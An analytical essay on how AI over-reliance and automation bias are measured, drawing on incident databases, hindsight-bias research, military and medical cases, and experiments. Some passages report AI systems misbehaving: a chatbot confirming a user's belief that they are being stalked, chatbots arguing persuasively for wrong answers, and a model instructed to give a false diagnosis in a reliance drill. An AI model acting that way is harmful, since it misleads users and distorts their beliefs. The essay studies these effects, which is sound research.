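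It is usually easy to show that a ship's position or a legal citation was wrong, but harder to show that a risk score was. NarxCare, which scores US patients' risk of misusing opioids, may give a high score to someone who never misuses them. That score could still be accurate if, say, three in ten patients with the same score misuse opioids. Only the results for many such patients can show whether the program overstates the risk.

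Jovchevski and colleagues propose a standard for deciding whether a person could have known that the system was wrong. Evidence counts as accessible if someone with the expertise the job requires could, with the best possible mental effort, have seen that it contradicted the system. Evidence that was technically available does not count if workload or poor design made it unreasonably hard to use. This rightly excludes a warning that an operator could have found only by abandoning three more urgent tasks. But "the best possible mental effort" is a lot to expect of someone six hours into a shift. It would be fairer to ask what other qualified people notice when doing the same job under the same conditions.

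A person can also have good reason to doubt an output without direct evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income will probably repay, but isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system learned from data with too few such applicants, but defers to it because it has usually been accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a more reliable judge is often rational, but they would call this decision biased if it proved wrong, because the officer ignored a known weakness that applied to this applicant. To code such a case, a reader would need to know what the officer already knew about the system.

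Investigators usually find it hardest to show that the person would have acted differently without the automation, because nobody can observe what did not happen. In the engine-fire experiment, 75% of pilots with the faulty automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. An investigator who knew only that a pilot had followed the bad advice could therefore estimate about a two-in-three chance (50 of every 75) that the automation was responsible.

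Real incidents rarely have such a comparison group. The best substitute is a judgement the person recorded before seeing the output, such as a doctor's own reading of a scan. A record of how the same person handled similar cases without the system would also help.

### Judging an error after the outcome is known

Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) is the classic experimental study of hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave people short accounts of events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with a list of possible outcomes. Readers who were told that a particular outcome had happened judged it more likely than readers who were not told. Being told also changed which details in the account they considered relevant. In further experiments, people who knew an outcome overestimated how much they would have foreseen without that knowledge, and how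 much others had foreseen without it. They were largely unaware of the effect.

Investigators should use everything they have learned since the incident to decide whether an output was wrong. Hindsight becomes a problem when they ask whether the person could have known this at the time. Someone who knows that the Royal Majesty ran aground will naturally pick out the lookouts' reports from everything else that happened on the bridge that evening.

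Knowing that an accident happened can make an earlier warning seem much stronger than it was. Suppose a navigation system is wrong on one voyage in 1,000, and a second instrument disagrees with it on 90% of those voyages. The second instrument also disagrees on 2% of the voyages when the system is right. In 100,000 voyages, the two would disagree 90 times when the system was wrong and 1,998 times when it was right. When an officer noticed a disagreement, the chance that the system was wrong would be only about 4%. An investigator who starts from a wreck knows that the disagreement came before a disaster, and may conclude that it clearly showed the system was wrong.

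A 4% chance that the position is wrong is still a good reason to spend five minutes checking it. An officer who doesn't check has made a mistake, but a less serious one than ignoring proof that the position is wrong. Its seriousness depends on how long the check takes and how bad the consequences could be, and a coder can assess both without considering the outcome.

People who code AI incident databases know that something went wrong or nearly did, because the databases include only harms and near-harms. Telling coders to be careful will probably not help much if, like Fischhoff's readers, they don't notice that knowing the outcome biases their judgment. Researchers could instead give them accounts that stop before the outcome, mix in accounts of uneventful cases, and ask whether the person should have checked. Aviation researchers could take the uneventful cases from cockpit observations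 of normal flights. This would be harder for researchers who rely on news stories, since the headline usually reveals the outcome.

### Who gets the blame

Even if a person clearly made an error, others may have done more to cause the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame tends to fall on the human nearest to an automated system, even when that person had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and she argues that an operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

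In the medical device reports, the maker of the home ECG attributed all five heart attack cases to user error, and Medtronic attributed some missed heart rhythms to "user confusion". Both companies had an obvious interest in blaming users, and they wrote much of the record that researchers later coded.

Kahn and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the people blamed had not over-relied on the system but their accusers had. The UK Post Office's faulty accounting system made money appear to be missing from local branches, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Their accusers accepted the system's figures despite substantial contrary evidence. A coder who looked only at the system's users would have attributed the over-reliance to the wrong people.

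Blame does not always shift towards the human. Kahn and colleagues note that after accidents involving autonomous vehicles, it often falls on the software, even when a person used the vehicle inappropriately. In AI incident databases, a category such as "AI failure" can also obscure the role of a person who should have caught the error. Elish's argument rests on case studies rather than a count of how often operators are unfairly blamed, so a coder cannot use it to judge which way a given report leans. It is still a reason to find out who wrote the report and what they stood to lose. The argument also does not clear operators of responsibility, since the Uber operator in Tempe was streaming a television show, whatever Uber had done to make her job harder.

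### Doctors who fear the police

The three-part test can show that a person over-relied without showing why. A doctor who refuses a patient a needed opioid because of a misleading NarxCare score meets all three conditions, but may have acted because they feared prosecution or losing their licence rather than because they believed the score.

Hoffmann reports that NarxCare's provider says its score should inform decisions rather than automate them. But according to Jovchevski and colleagues, doctors who depart from the program's recommendations may be marked as "overprescribers", which could damage their reputations. Hoffmann also reports that prescriptions have fallen overall.

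Fear and automation bias would both lead a doctor to follow the score, so a fall in prescriptions doesn't show which is responsible. Researchers could compare states that require police to get a warrant for the data with similar states that don't. If doctors follow the score more closely where police have easier access, fear is a likely reason. If they follow it just as closely everywhere, automation bias becomes more plausible, although licensing boards could still frighten them. Hoffmann doesn't make this comparison or report how many doctors follow scores they disbelieve.

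Similar motives exist in the courts. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS were particularly reliable at predicting behaviour but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. A judge who releases someone against a tool's score may have to defend that decision alone if the person reoffends.

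### Two missile defence systems

Comparing organisations that use similar technology can help separate an operator's bias from the effects of training and rules. Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's use of Patriot with the US Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems detect and track aircraft and missiles and can fire at them. Both can leave identification and firing decisions to people, recommend targets for a person to approve, or fire automatically unless someone stops them.

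The Army preferred Patriot's automatic mode because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made that mode the default. In a review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. Other critics said the training relied on routine drills at the expense of judgement. Patriot had also performed well in the 1991 Gulf War. Kahn and colleagues quote a description of operators as biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

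In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 that the system had misidentified, killing three aircrew. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was only recommending targets, and a person confirmed the wrong one. Jovchevski and colleagues add that operators had noticed that some displays were incorrect, so they had reason to doubt the system. It is less clear that they had time to act on it, since Army guidance warned that operators would have very little time to decide when the system identified a ballistic missile.

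The Navy gave people a larger part in the decision. Several qualified sailors help identify each target, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual warned that the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones might not be working properly. But in 1988 the USS Vincennes, which used Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and had received warnings of an attack, relied too little on the system.

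More than one Patriot unit made the same kind of error after similar training and under the same default mode, so an individual operator's excessive trust is a less convincing explanation on its own. But the comparison with the Navy covers only a few accidents, 15 years apart and in very different battles, so it cannot show how much Army policy contributed or that the Navy's approach is safer. A better test would compare Patriot crews with different training or default modes.

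A US missile strike killed more than 100 children at a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed staff who had relied too heavily on AI to flag outdated intelligence, along with time pressure and staff cuts, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek, so outsiders cannot yet check how much over-reliance contributed.

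### How well coders agree

If over-reliance is this hard to establish in a single case, people who code hundreds of short reports are likely to disagree about it. Researchers measure this disagreement by having a second person independently label some of the same incidents. Some studies in the table did this, in different ways, and others did not. Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa both measure agreement and correct for chance.

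| Study | Who checked the labels | What they labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | One author, who labelled 100 incidents without seeing the models' labels | Over-reliance: yes or no | Kappa 0.528 |
| Wang and colleagues | Two authors, on 139 incidents | Twelve kinds of failure | Kappa 0.74 to 0.93 |
| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Two team members, on 150 incidents | One main kind of failure | Alpha 0.67 |
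| *The Agent Incident Registry* | A second reviewer who could see the first labels, on all 487 records | Who or what acted, how, and with what result | None reported |

Agreement was much higher in Wang and colleagues' study than in Ibrahim and colleagues', probably in part because Wang and colleagues based their categories on observable evidence rather than on intentions or mental states. A coder can often tell from an article whether anyone noticed an error before it affected other people, but it is harder to tell whether someone "trusted AI systems too much", as Ibrahim and colleagues asked their models to judge.

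The gap may have other causes. Wang and colleagues' coders had developed the categories themselves, and new coders using those categories might agree less often. The original coders could also read the news reports behind each entry, while Ibrahim and colleagues' models had only a title and description.

Wang and colleagues also reached some of their agreement by not asking whether anyone should have noticed an error, which is the hardest question. Their kappa for errors that nobody noticed in time was 0.80, but this category includes both Deloitte's invented references, which the firm could have checked, and Lovable's faulty login code, which many of its users could not have read.

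*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the October 2026 study of 1,331 incidents involving children, treats its findings on kinds of failure as provisional. By convention, an alpha (a measure of agreement between coders) above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. The study assigned 146 incidents (11%) to "Overreliance or Misleading Anthropomorphic Design", a category that combines a child's behavior with a company's design choices. One example is the 14-year-old who died after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Two coders could agree on this label even if one was thinking of his dependence on the chatbot and the other of the chatbot's design.

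*The Agent Incident Registry* gives no agreement figure because its second reviewer was checking existing labels, and people who can see a label are more likely to accept it, which would have inflated the figure. The registry marks 113 records in which it is debatable who or what acted. Its totals show that these make up 17% of the records labelled as an agent acting (65 of 380) and 45% of the rest (48 of 107). These other records include all 36 in which a person acted on an AI's output, the group most likely to contain over-reliance.

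High agreement between coders does not prove that their labels are right. Two coders who read the same article could easily agree on the wrong cause if its writer had accepted a manufacturer's claim that the user made a mistake.

### How coding errors change a count

Coding errors can greatly change the share of incidents that appear to involve over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues found over-reliance in 147 of 1,339 incidents, or 11%. The results below follow from the accuracy figures in their check of 100 incidents.

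| | Author: over-reliance | Author: not over-reliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models: over-reliance | 26 | 11 | 37 |
| Models: not over-reliance | 11 | 52 | 63 |

If the author was right each time, the models were correct in 26 of the 37 incidents they labelled as over-reliance. They also missed 11 cases among the 63 they rejected. Applying these rates to the whole database gives:

correctly labelled cases = 147 × 26/37 ≈ 103

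missed cases = 1,192 × 11/63 ≈ 208

total = 103 + 208 ≈ 311, or 23% of 1,339

The share doubles even though the models wrongly accepted 11 incidents in the sample and wrongly rejected the same number. They rejected about eight times as many incidents as they accepted, so a modest rate of wrong rejections adds far more cases than the wrong acceptances take away.

However, the published check is inconsistent. Ibrahim and colleagues say they drew 50 incidents that all three models had labelled as over-reliance and 50 that the models had not. The models' positive rate in the sample should therefore be 50%, but the results give it as 37%. The stated sample also conflicts with the other figures. If the models labelled 50 incidents as over-reliance, the author labelled 37, and their labels matched on 78, then they agreed on 32.5 cases of over-reliance, which is impossible. Rounding to 32 or 33 and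 repeating the correction gives a share of 14% to 16%, rather than 23%.

The sample is also small. Even if the table is right, 11 missed cases among 63 is consistent with a true rate of about 10% to 29%, or roughly 120 to 340 missed cases in the whole database. The correction therefore should not replace the 11% as an estimate, though it does show how sensitive that figure is to coding errors.

The calculation also assumes that one author's judgement was correct, although that author relied on the same thin descriptions and risked the same hindsight bias. Ibrahim and colleagues use their labels only to describe trends, and say that stronger claims would need more human coders and a larger sample. Even a trend could be misleading if the models missed fewer cases in recent years, for instance because newer entries had fuller descriptions.

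### Better ways to code reports

Researchers can reduce these problems by asking coders to record what people did instead of what they felt. A coder could note whether the person opened the original source, what other evidence was on the screen, how long the person took, and what they did after a warning. Wang and colleagues followed a similar principle when they revised their categories to separate incidents in which nobody had time to intervene from those in which someone tried and failed.

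Coders following this approach will often have to write "unknown", and researchers should publish those cases instead of counting them as "no". *The Agent Incident Registry* does something similar for records in which it is debatable who or what acted. It reports actual harm in 33% of the records labelled as an agent acting. Assigning the contested labels in whichever way lowers or raises that figure most gives a range of 27% to 42%. A comparable range for over-reliance would probably be wide, but it would show readers how much the result depends on the coders' judgement.

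Recording several causes for each incident would also keep one cause from obscuring another. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed the student. The study assigns each incident one main failure, in this case poor reliability. It mentions the lack of a human check before the armed response as a contributing failure but leaves it out of the totals. Someone using those totals to decide where schools need better supervision would miss this case.

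*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, allows several causes and several responsible parties for each incident. Two researchers coded the reports separately and discussed their disagreements every week, though the method section gives no agreement figure. Their categories cover users, developers, organisations that adopt AI, and governments, as well as the technology. Coding several causes would suit the Patriot shootdowns, in which the Defense Science Board found a series of human and technical failures. But a long list of causes is useful only if each one made a difference, so coders should ask whether the harm would probably have happened without it.

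Logs can provide evidence that a written report lacks. They can also show a pattern across many decisions, which matters because, as Hoffmann points out, biases are hard to detect in a single decision. If a program is known to be wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer approves all 1,000 of its recommendations, the reviewer has probably accepted about 50 wrong ones. An auditor can work this out before any of them causes harm, so knowledge of the outcome cannot distort the auditor's judgment.

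An investigator could not tell from the same log why the reviewer approved everything. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss Lavender, a program that the Israeli military used to produce lists of potential targets in Gaza. Evidence suggests that analysts often approved its suggestions with little scrutiny, sometimes after a few seconds each. Some observers have called this automation bias. To the extent that analysts lacked the time to verify the targets, Jovchevski and colleagues instead attribute the resulting deaths to wrongful use of the system. An investigator who finds approvals a few seconds apart therefore also needs to know who set the pace and how many decisions each analyst had to make in a shift.

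## Experiments and usage records as a check on incident findings

Researchers who run experiments know things that incident investigators have to guess. They plant the wrong output themselves, so they know it was wrong. By giving the same task to people without the system, they learn how many would have made the mistake anyway. They also count every decision, including the harmless ones, so they can report a rate. But they usually have to use invented cases with low stakes, and people may behave differently when a real patient is waiting.

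### Prescribing with right and wrong alerts

Hospital software often warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested what happens when the warnings are wrong. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one dangerous prescription, such as a wrong dose. For three patients the software gave no alerts, and for three it flagged the dangerous drug. For the other three it missed the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time, and the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always double-check.

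| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous prescription (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students missed 78 of every 100 dangerous prescriptions when the software failed to alert them, and 49 of every 100 when they worked without alerts. The software's silence therefore accounts for only about 29 of the 78 misses, or 37%. When students withheld safe drugs, the false alert accounts for 57 of 64 cases, or 88%. An investigator would have good reason to suspect the alert in a real commission error of this kind, but an omission error might well have happened without the software. Medical device reports don't contain the information needed to work this out.

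The experiment also measured how much the alerts helped, which researchers cannot learn from failures alone. On these figures, students would miss fewer dangerous prescriptions with the software than without it, unless it failed to flag more than about 59% of them. The calculation assumes that students would not change their habits as they learned how reliable the software was, and it leaves out the safe drugs they withheld.

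Lyell and colleagues warn against applying their rates to working hospitals. The students had little experience of prescribing, and their mistakes hurt nobody.

### Whether experience protects people

Radiologists have years of practice at the task the software is meant to help with. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

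*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment on detecting aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Nine readers judged 20 scans twice, once with the AI's markings and once without. The table shows how often the readers rated a scan as clear when the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm, and how often they did so without the AI.

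| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear: no AI | Brain scans rated clear: false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In the mammography study, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study, these readers averaged over 15 years of experience. Expertise may still sometimes protect readers, because false findings did not change how often the most experienced readers of brain scans rated the scans clear. Both results come from small samples, with only five very experienced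 readers in the mammography study and 30 readings behind each brain-scan percentage.

Experience may also help people reject a system's false findings more than it helps them notice problems the system misses. An expert can examine a false finding, but nothing prompts them to look for a problem the system hasn't flagged. That would fit the simulator study in which more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, though none of these experiments tested this explanation.

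The mammography figures compare radiologists' scores after right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how the same radiologists would have scored with no suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated. The mammography study therefore measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, rather than how they work with a product they know.

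### When people resist the advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in public-sector decisions and did not find it. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, and a second experiment gave the same result.

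This conflicts less with the medical experiments than it seems to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to a machine than to a person who gives the same advice. The prescribing experiment tested whether people do worse with wrong advice than with no advice. Both findings can be true if people follow bad advice from either source.

In the second experiment, however, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock predictive policing system, officers followed the AI's recommendations when these matched their own intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference.

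Selective deference, or accepting a system's output when it fits what one already believes, is hard to see in an incident report. If a detective arrests the wrong person after a face recognition match, the file may show that the detective accepted the match but not that they already suspected that person. The same detective might reject an equally good match to someone else. Telling police to trust the software less would not solve this, because they already distrust it when its matches contradict their suspicions.

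People can also reject a system that is right. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether people were lying after seeing an AI's verdict. With the more accurate AI, their ratings differed from its rating by an average of 26 points when it was very confident that someone was lying, but by 15 points when it was very confident that someone was telling the truth. Ratings will tend to differ more from confident verdicts than from cautious ones, because confident verdicts are further from the middle of the scale, but that does not explain why participants disagreed more with accusations.

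### Chatbots that give wrong answers

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions chosen because an AI would get them wrong. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, and the model used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always made up an answer. Participants could decline to answer any question.

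When no money was at stake, participants with access to the AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it. The experiments show what people do when the AI fails, not how AI affects accuracy in general. Access would presumably help on questions the AI usually gets right, and three leading models the researchers also tried were often right on all but the hardest question.

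Most of the additional errors were on questions that people would otherwise have declined to answer. In the fourth experiment, participants without AI and with no money at stake gave about 28 right answers and 40 wrong ones for every 100 questions, and declined the other 32. With AI, they gave 11 right answers and 87 wrong ones, and declined only 2. Of the 47 additional wrong answers, about 30 replaced declined questions and 17 replaced correct answers. In the third experiment, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and access to AI raised the average from 30 to 76 when no money was at stake.

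Someone who gives a confident wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know" has done harm if another person acts on it. An incident report would probably record the wrong answer, but not that the person would otherwise have admitted to not knowing.

Financial incentives helped a little. In some groups, participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, these incentives raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, compared with 27% among participants without AI. The improvement suggests that part of the problem is too little effort. Lawyers and doctors have much more at stake, but they usually lose it only if someone discovers the error.

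*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how much difference it makes when people discover errors. Participants answered 30 two-option reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others.

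Participants who learned after each conversation whether their final answer was correct adjusted their trust well. The chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two chatbots were equally persuasive. Discussing a question for up to five minutes did not by itself teach participants whether to trust the chatbot.

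In ordinary work, feedback on an error may come months later or never. A lawyer learns that a citation is false only if an opponent or judge checks it. People whose errors go unnoticed have no reason to change their habits, and their errors produce no incident reports. Incident reports therefore overrepresent people who find out that they relied on the system too much.

In another of these experiments, chatbots persuaded participants 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had found no such preference for machines, but their participants received a prediction they could not discuss. A chatbot that argues for its answer may be harder to resist than a score alone, and Jones and colleagues did find conversations much more persuasive than a single line stating the answer.

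### Human and AI teams

Single experiments can be unrepresentative, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual results spread around the average). If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it.

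Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI by itself. In these, the team did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, had found a similar pattern.

This shortfall does not by itself show over-reliance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down the 2024 results by who was better at the task. The team outperformed the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better.

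If people had copied the stronger AI's answers, they would have matched its performance. In a task with right and wrong answers, doing worse than the AI means they introduced more errors than they corrected. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a doctor overrules it in 20. The doctor corrects 6 of its 10 errors but replaces 14 correct answers with wrong ones, so the team gets 82 right. Over-reliance accounts for 4 of the team's 18 errors, and under-reliance for the other 14.

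The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of experts, says early evidence suggests that reliance on AI tools can encourage automation bias and weaken critical thinking. The experiments on wrong advice support the claim about automation bias. The meta-analyses do not contradict it, but they make the remedy less clear. Telling people to doubt the AI more would have helped the students who withheld safe drugs, but it would make the doctor in the example perform worse unless the doctor also got better at telling which answers to doubt.

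The new meta-analysis has its own weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone, but they describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

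### What real conversations show

Usage records avoid the artificial setting of an experiment. They also show how much people use a system, which incident databases do not. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Anthropic's chatbot Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

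The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgement with the AI's, or leading them to hand over personal decisions and actions. One AI model filtered out conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers saw summaries of groups of similar conversations rather than private messages.

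The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which applied to 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. In a typical example, a user believed that relatives or the government were stalking them, and the chatbot confirmed their suspicions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

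These ratings describe what a conversation could lead to. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. The doctor could therefore mislead the patient, but most patients come to no harm. Similarly, someone might ask a chatbot to write a difficult message, send it unchanged and be glad they did.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,000, and of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%, about one in 5,600. Some users sent messages the AI had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot, and most users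 who had adopted a distorted belief still held it and so had nothing to report.

Other people are unlikely to report these conversations either. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average, so a system that relies on user complaints would probably miss many of them.

The ratings are approximate. The model's rating was within one level of a human's on a four-level scale in over 95% of the test cases, but this standard counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match. A model that rated everything "mild" would meet it in every case except those a human rated "severe". The published agreement is therefore only weak evidence for a rate as small as 0.076%.

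Disempowerment also overlaps only partly with over-reliance. A user who accepts a chatbot's false claim about a government plot has over-relied on it, but one who lets it settle a moral question may not have received any wrong output. A programmer who installs faulty code without testing it has over-relied on the AI without any threat to their values or beliefs about the world. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and had a low rate of disempowerment, but that rate does not show whether programmers checked the code. To find out, researchers would need to know whether the code worked and what the programmer did with it after the conversation.

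### Planting errors in live work

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that organisations secretly alter an AI system's output and watch whether the user notices. These reliance drills would bring the main advantage of experiments, a known error, into the workplace. They resemble the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff to see who clicks on them.

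The organisation first chooses a mistake to plant, one serious enough to matter but not so obvious that anyone would catch it. An investigator can edit the output by hand or instruct the model to mislead. In one demonstration, researchers told a small OpenAI model to give a false answer to a medical question, and it convincingly attributed a heart sound to the wrong disease. If the user accepts the planted mistake, the organisation steps in before the error can cause harm, then offers a warning or training.

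Drills carry some risk. An emergency could begin while a doctor is looking at a drill's false diagnosis, so Hunter and colleagues suggest letting some doctors suspend drills. They rule out live drills in nuclear weapons command. Staff who expect tricks may also become anxious, switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor, or start rejecting good advice.

The proposal comes without results from a workplace, and a failed drill would not by itself show over-reliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. Medical students in the prescribing experiment missed 49% of dangerous prescriptions without any software, so a hospital that planted similar errors and found that its staff missed 78% could attribute only part of that result to the software. To estimate how much, it would have to give some staff the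 same cases without AI.

A few drills would not measure one person's detection rate precisely. If a doctor catches 8 of 10 planted errors, the doctor's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Pooling the results for a whole department would give a more useful figure. If the department catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%, provided the errors are fairly independent of each other.

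A user could also pass every drill by rejecting everything the AI suggests, so the organisation would need to record how often staff overrule correct outputs as well as how often they catch planted errors. A manager would learn more about human oversight from these two rates than from any number of incident reports, as long as the planted errors resembled the ones the system really makes.

### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

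Experiments confirm the central finding of the incident record, that people act on wrong outputs they could have checked, and that a warning is often not enough to prevent this. The medical students knew that the alerts could be wrong and had a reference book on the same screen, yet they withheld the safe drug in nearly two-thirds of cases with a false alert. This makes it easier to believe the accounts of law students who stopped checking even though they had learned about invented citations.

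Incidents involving ships' officers, lawyers and missile crews show that trained people over-rely on automation. These incidents cannot show whether training helps, because nobody knows how many trained and untrained people faced the same error. The radiology experiments suggest that training helps, at least against false suggestions, though not always enough.

The experimental and usage figures cover different sets of cases. Students followed 64% of false alerts, a rate that counts only cases where the system was wrong. The finding that under 0.1% of Claude conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs covers all conversations, including the great majority in which nothing went wrong. If prescribing software gave a false alert for one patient in 100, and doctors followed false alerts as often as the students did, those alerts would lead them to withhold a safe drug from about 0.6%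 of patients. That is much closer to the rate in the usage records, and many of those patients would suffer no harm that anyone reported.

Experiments may also get the rate wrong for real workplaces. The supposed mammography AI was wrong in 30% of the test cases after its first ten suggestions, and the film chatbot was wrong almost every time. People tend to watch a reliable system less closely, so they might miss a larger share of the errors from a product that rarely fails. But professionals have more to lose than volunteers, so they might check more carefully. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

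Incident reports and experiments disagree more about causes. Lawyers who filed invented citations often blamed short deadlines and other pressures. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated patient histories made a measurable difference to the students' errors. The lawyers may still be right, because the students had plenty of time to resume their work, and Lyell and colleagues suspect that the complicated cases were not much harder than the simple ones. But the result is a reason not to accept pressure as the explanation just because many people offer it.

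The clearest gap concerns under-reliance, which appears throughout the experiments but seldom in AI incident databases. In the experiments, students overrode 8% of correct warnings about dangerous drugs, some because the patient usually took that dose, and teams performed worse than a stronger AI working alone. Such cases seldom reach the databases, mainly because the databases collect harms that involve an AI system. When a radiologist dismisses a correct AI finding and a patient's cancer goes untreated, the event looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. The patient may never learn that the software was right, the manufacturer has no malfunction to report, and a journalist has no AI failure to write about.

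Under-reliance does appear where a system's output is routinely recorded. Because the equipment kept its own record, investigators could establish that the crew of Air France Flight 447 failed to act on a correct stall warning, and that the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes had shown a civilian aircraft climbing. A hospital could do the same by storing the AI's finding and the radiologist's decision for every scan and comparing both with later diagnoses. The comparison would reveal the cancers that radiologists missed after a false all-clear from the AI, as well as those they missed by dismissing a correct warning.
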